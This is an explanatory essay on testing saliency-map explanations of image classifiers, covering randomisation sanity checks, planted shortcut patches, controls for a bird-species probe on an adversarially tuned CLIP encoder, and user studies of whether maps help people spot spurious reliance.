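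Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide whether a method passes a check that compares its maps for trained and random networks. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even a random network may highlight the digit, and the two maps will match however good the method is. They made pictures for which the correct map should change with training. Each picture joined an image from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to an image from another, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation now marked the espresso in the trained network and both halves in the random one, so it passed. They conclude that the check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is mostly example maps, but the argument is convincing, and it applies to bird photographs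 with a single bird in the middle.

Maps can also change for a reason unrelated to their correctness. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 paper, suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and so add noise to its gradients. AFT makes an encoder unusually smooth, so randomising its weights would probably turn the clean map into speckle whether or not that map was correct. We would therefore learn very little about AFT from its passing the randomisation check.

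Researchers still use the randomisation check, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a transformer designed for interpretability and finds that the maps change greatly. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a map can depend on every weight in the network and still mark the wrong region. Grad-CAM passes the check, yet Heo and colleagues easily made it produce misleading maps.

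### Planting a shortcut

It's easier to judge a map when we know what the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, arranged this by adding a signal to the training images of one class. They used a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They then measured how strongly each model relied on the signal:

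$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\big[\text{predicts the marked class with the signal}\;\big|\;\text{predicts another class without it}\big].$$

If a model assigns 200 X-rays to classes other than the marked one, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to the marked class, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues compared models that scored above 0.85 with models that scored below 0.1 for every signal.

The table shows the structural similarity between the simple-gradient maps of tagged images and a map that marks only the tag. The paper counts scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

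| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but nearly as much when it didn't. On the dog photographs, they highlighted the tag slightly more when the model didn't use it. Some of the similarity between the maps may come from areas that are empty in both. Even so, a highlighted tag in a gradient map is poor evidence that the model relies on the tag. The maps also couldn't reliably show reliance on the blurred background.

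Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on images without the tag, which is what a user would have if nobody suspected the tag. The similarity of their gradient maps was between 0.32 and 0.42, and they conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. These similarities are fairly low, so the maps did differ, but a user with only one model can't make this comparison, and two sound models trained with different seeds might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively, but it also evaluates explanations by comparing models with and without a shortcut.

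### A test for the bird project

Suppose the bird project wants to know whether tuning CLIP on ImageNet with AFT makes a probe for bird species rely more on the birds. It would train probes the same way on the original and tuned encoders, and map the difference between two class scores so that a shift shared by all classes can't affect the maps. The comparison would need these controls.

| Control | What it rules out |
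|---|---|
| Randomly drawn test images | Someone picked the images with the best maps |
| Outlines of the birds, with chance levels | The maps are tidy but miss the bird |
| Accuracy beside every map score | The maps explain a classifier that is guessing |
| SmoothGrad on the original encoder | A better way of drawing the map would have done as well |
| Probes trained on shuffled labels | The maps look the same whatever the probe has learned |
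| A differently tuned encoder of equal accuracy | Any further training would have had this effect |
| Several seeds for the tuning and the probes | One lucky run produced the gain |

The number of images matters as much as how the project samples them. An accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 images and about 2 with 500.

The differently tuned encoder should match AFT's accuracy on the birds, not on ImageNet, since AFT can lose much more accuracy on fine-grained datasets than on ImageNet. FARE is an obvious choice for separating the effect of AFT's additions from that of adversarial training in general. An encoder tuned on unaltered images would show whether adversarial training is needed at all. Repeating only the probe with different seeds would take little compute but would not be enough, so the project should repeat the tuning too.

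The shuffled-label control is similar to one that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for probes of language models. They gave each word an arbitrary label and compared a probe's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on real ones, because a probe that does well on both may simply be good at memorising. For saliency maps, the project would compare localisation scores instead. It would shuffle the species labels across photographs, since renaming the species would leave the task unchanged. The control works even if a linear probe can't memorise thousands of shuffled labels, as is often the case, because it only needs class weights that contain no knowledge of birds.

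Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of the map on the bird came out as follows.

| Encoder | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 28% |
| Tuned | 60% | 52% |

Suppose tuning raised the share by 30 points with real labels and by 24 with shuffled ones. Only 6 points of the gain would then depend on what the probe learned about species. Such a result is quite likely for AFT, because its objective limits the gradient for every probe direction. The maps could still be right, because the tuned encoder might respond mostly to birds, in which case even a probe trained on shuffled labels would depend on the bird. Or tuning might have made the gradient cleaner without changing which parts of the image affect the embedding. Only editing the images can distinguish these two cases.

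### Editing the object and the background

Write $m(o,b)$ for the margin of a photograph with object $o$ and background $b$, meaning the score of the correct species minus the highest other score. If $o'$ is a bird of another species and $b'$ is a background from another species' photograph, the reliance on each is

$$R_{\text{object}}=\mathbb E\big[m(o,b)-m(o',b)\big],\qquad R_{\text{background}}=\mathbb E\big[m(o,b)-m(o,b')\big].$$

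These numbers depend on the size of the probe's weights. If they are 3 and 2 for the original encoder and 6 and 4 for the tuned one, the tuned probe may just have weights twice as large. The background, the second number in each pair, accounts for 40% of the total in both. The project should therefore report the background's share as well as the two raw values.

Cutting a bird out and pasting it elsewhere leaves visible edges, which can lower accuracy whatever the new background contains. To control for this, the project can also paste each bird onto a background from another photograph of its own species. If accuracy is 90% on untouched photographs, 86% with a background from the same species and 70% with one from a different species, pasting accounts for 4 points of the drop and the background's content for 16.

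Swapping backgrounds doesn't show which part of the bird matters. To test that, the project could give a sparrow the bill of a similar species and compare the effect with that of an equally large edit elsewhere on the bird. The second edit is important because any visible change may lower the score a little. DeGrave and colleagues took the same precaution with their X-rays.

Natural backgrounds are hard to use in a test because nobody knows beforehand how much a sound model should use them. Water, for example, is fair evidence for a duck. A planted shortcut avoids that problem, and the tester can set its strength by choosing how often it matches the label in the probe's training images.

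### A worked example with a planted shortcut

In this hypothetical example, the project pastes a small patch into the corner of every photograph, with a different pattern for each species, and trains a probe on each encoder. In the test photographs, the patch matches either the correct species or another one. The table shows results for the original encoder and two possible results for the tuned encoder.

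| | Original | Tuned, still uses the patch | Tuned, relies on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matching patch | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy, swapped patch | 45% | 45% | 85% |
| Accuracy, bird removed, matching patch | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Share of map on the patch | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of map on the bird | 25% | 75% | 75% |

In the first two columns, swapping the patch halves the accuracy of both classifiers, and both still identify half of the species when the bird is gone. Yet the tuned encoder's map puts only 5% of its saliency on the patch, compared with 40% for the original's. The tuned map looks far better and would score higher on any localisation test, but it shows the classifier's reliance on the patch less accurately. Someone who used it to look for shortcuts would probably miss one that accounts for half of the correct answers.

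Accuracy doesn't convert into saliency at a fixed rate, so 40% isn't necessarily the right share for the patch. But if the patch matters equally to both classifiers, faithful maps of the two should give it roughly equal weight.

The last two columns have identical maps, but swapping the patch lowers the third classifier's accuracy by only 3 points, and this classifier rarely identifies the species correctly when the bird isn't visible. This is the pattern that would support a claim that the classifier relies on the object. The claim would extend beyond one run and one artificial patch only if the same pattern appeared with several seeds and swapping natural backgrounds also reduced accuracy less than it does with the original encoder. If the differently tuned encoder of equal accuracy shows the same pattern, the improvement is real but can't be attributed to AFT specifically.

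The project could also test the maps themselves by training probes on photographs in which the patch matches the species 20%, 60% or 100% of the time. Suppose that swapping the patch then lowers accuracy by 5, 20 and 45 points, respectively. If the map is faithful, the patch's share of the saliency should increase with the size of the drop, perhaps from 4% to 15% to 35%. If it stays at 5% throughout, the map doesn't track reliance on the patch.

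I expect AFT's result to be closer to the middle column than to the last one, at least in how much the classifier uses the patch, because AFT doesn't train the encoder to ignore anything large enough to see. This is only a prediction, but testing it would take little compute compared with the tuning.

### Whether cleaner maps help people find errors anyway

This may ask too much of an explanation, since a map can help users inspect a model without improving it. If a goldfinch probe relies on thistles, a user could miss this in a speckled map but see it in a clean map of the thistles, even if the probe's reliance hasn't changed. I think this is the best argument for AFT's maps, but it depends on the maps becoming more faithful. The middle column of the example shows the result when maps only become tidier.

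A claim about reliance also depends on what people do with the maps. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some participants saw only its predictions, and others also saw an explanation. The researchers warned half the groups that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median rating from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user named in advance.

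| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective unless participants knew about the signal, and that even then only the concept scores led them to reject the faulty model. The SmoothGrad results seem slightly better than that to me. When participants weren't warned about the signal, the maps lowered the median rating of the model that relied on a planted shortcut from 4 to 3, which the paper reports as statistically significant, and left the sound model's rating at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a typical participant still didn't reject the shortcut model.

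Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that saliency maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. Gong and colleagues ran a small user study, but it didn't ask participants why the model had made mistakes.

None of these studies showed people maps from an encoder before and after AFT and asked them to find a known shortcut. The planted patch would make such a test straightforward. Participants would see maps from either the original or the tuned encoder, for probes that use the patch and probes that ignore it, and say whether they would trust the classifier. If people who saw the tuned encoder's maps rejected more of the probes that use the patch, without rejecting more of those that ignore it, the cleaner maps would be useful even if reliance had not changed.
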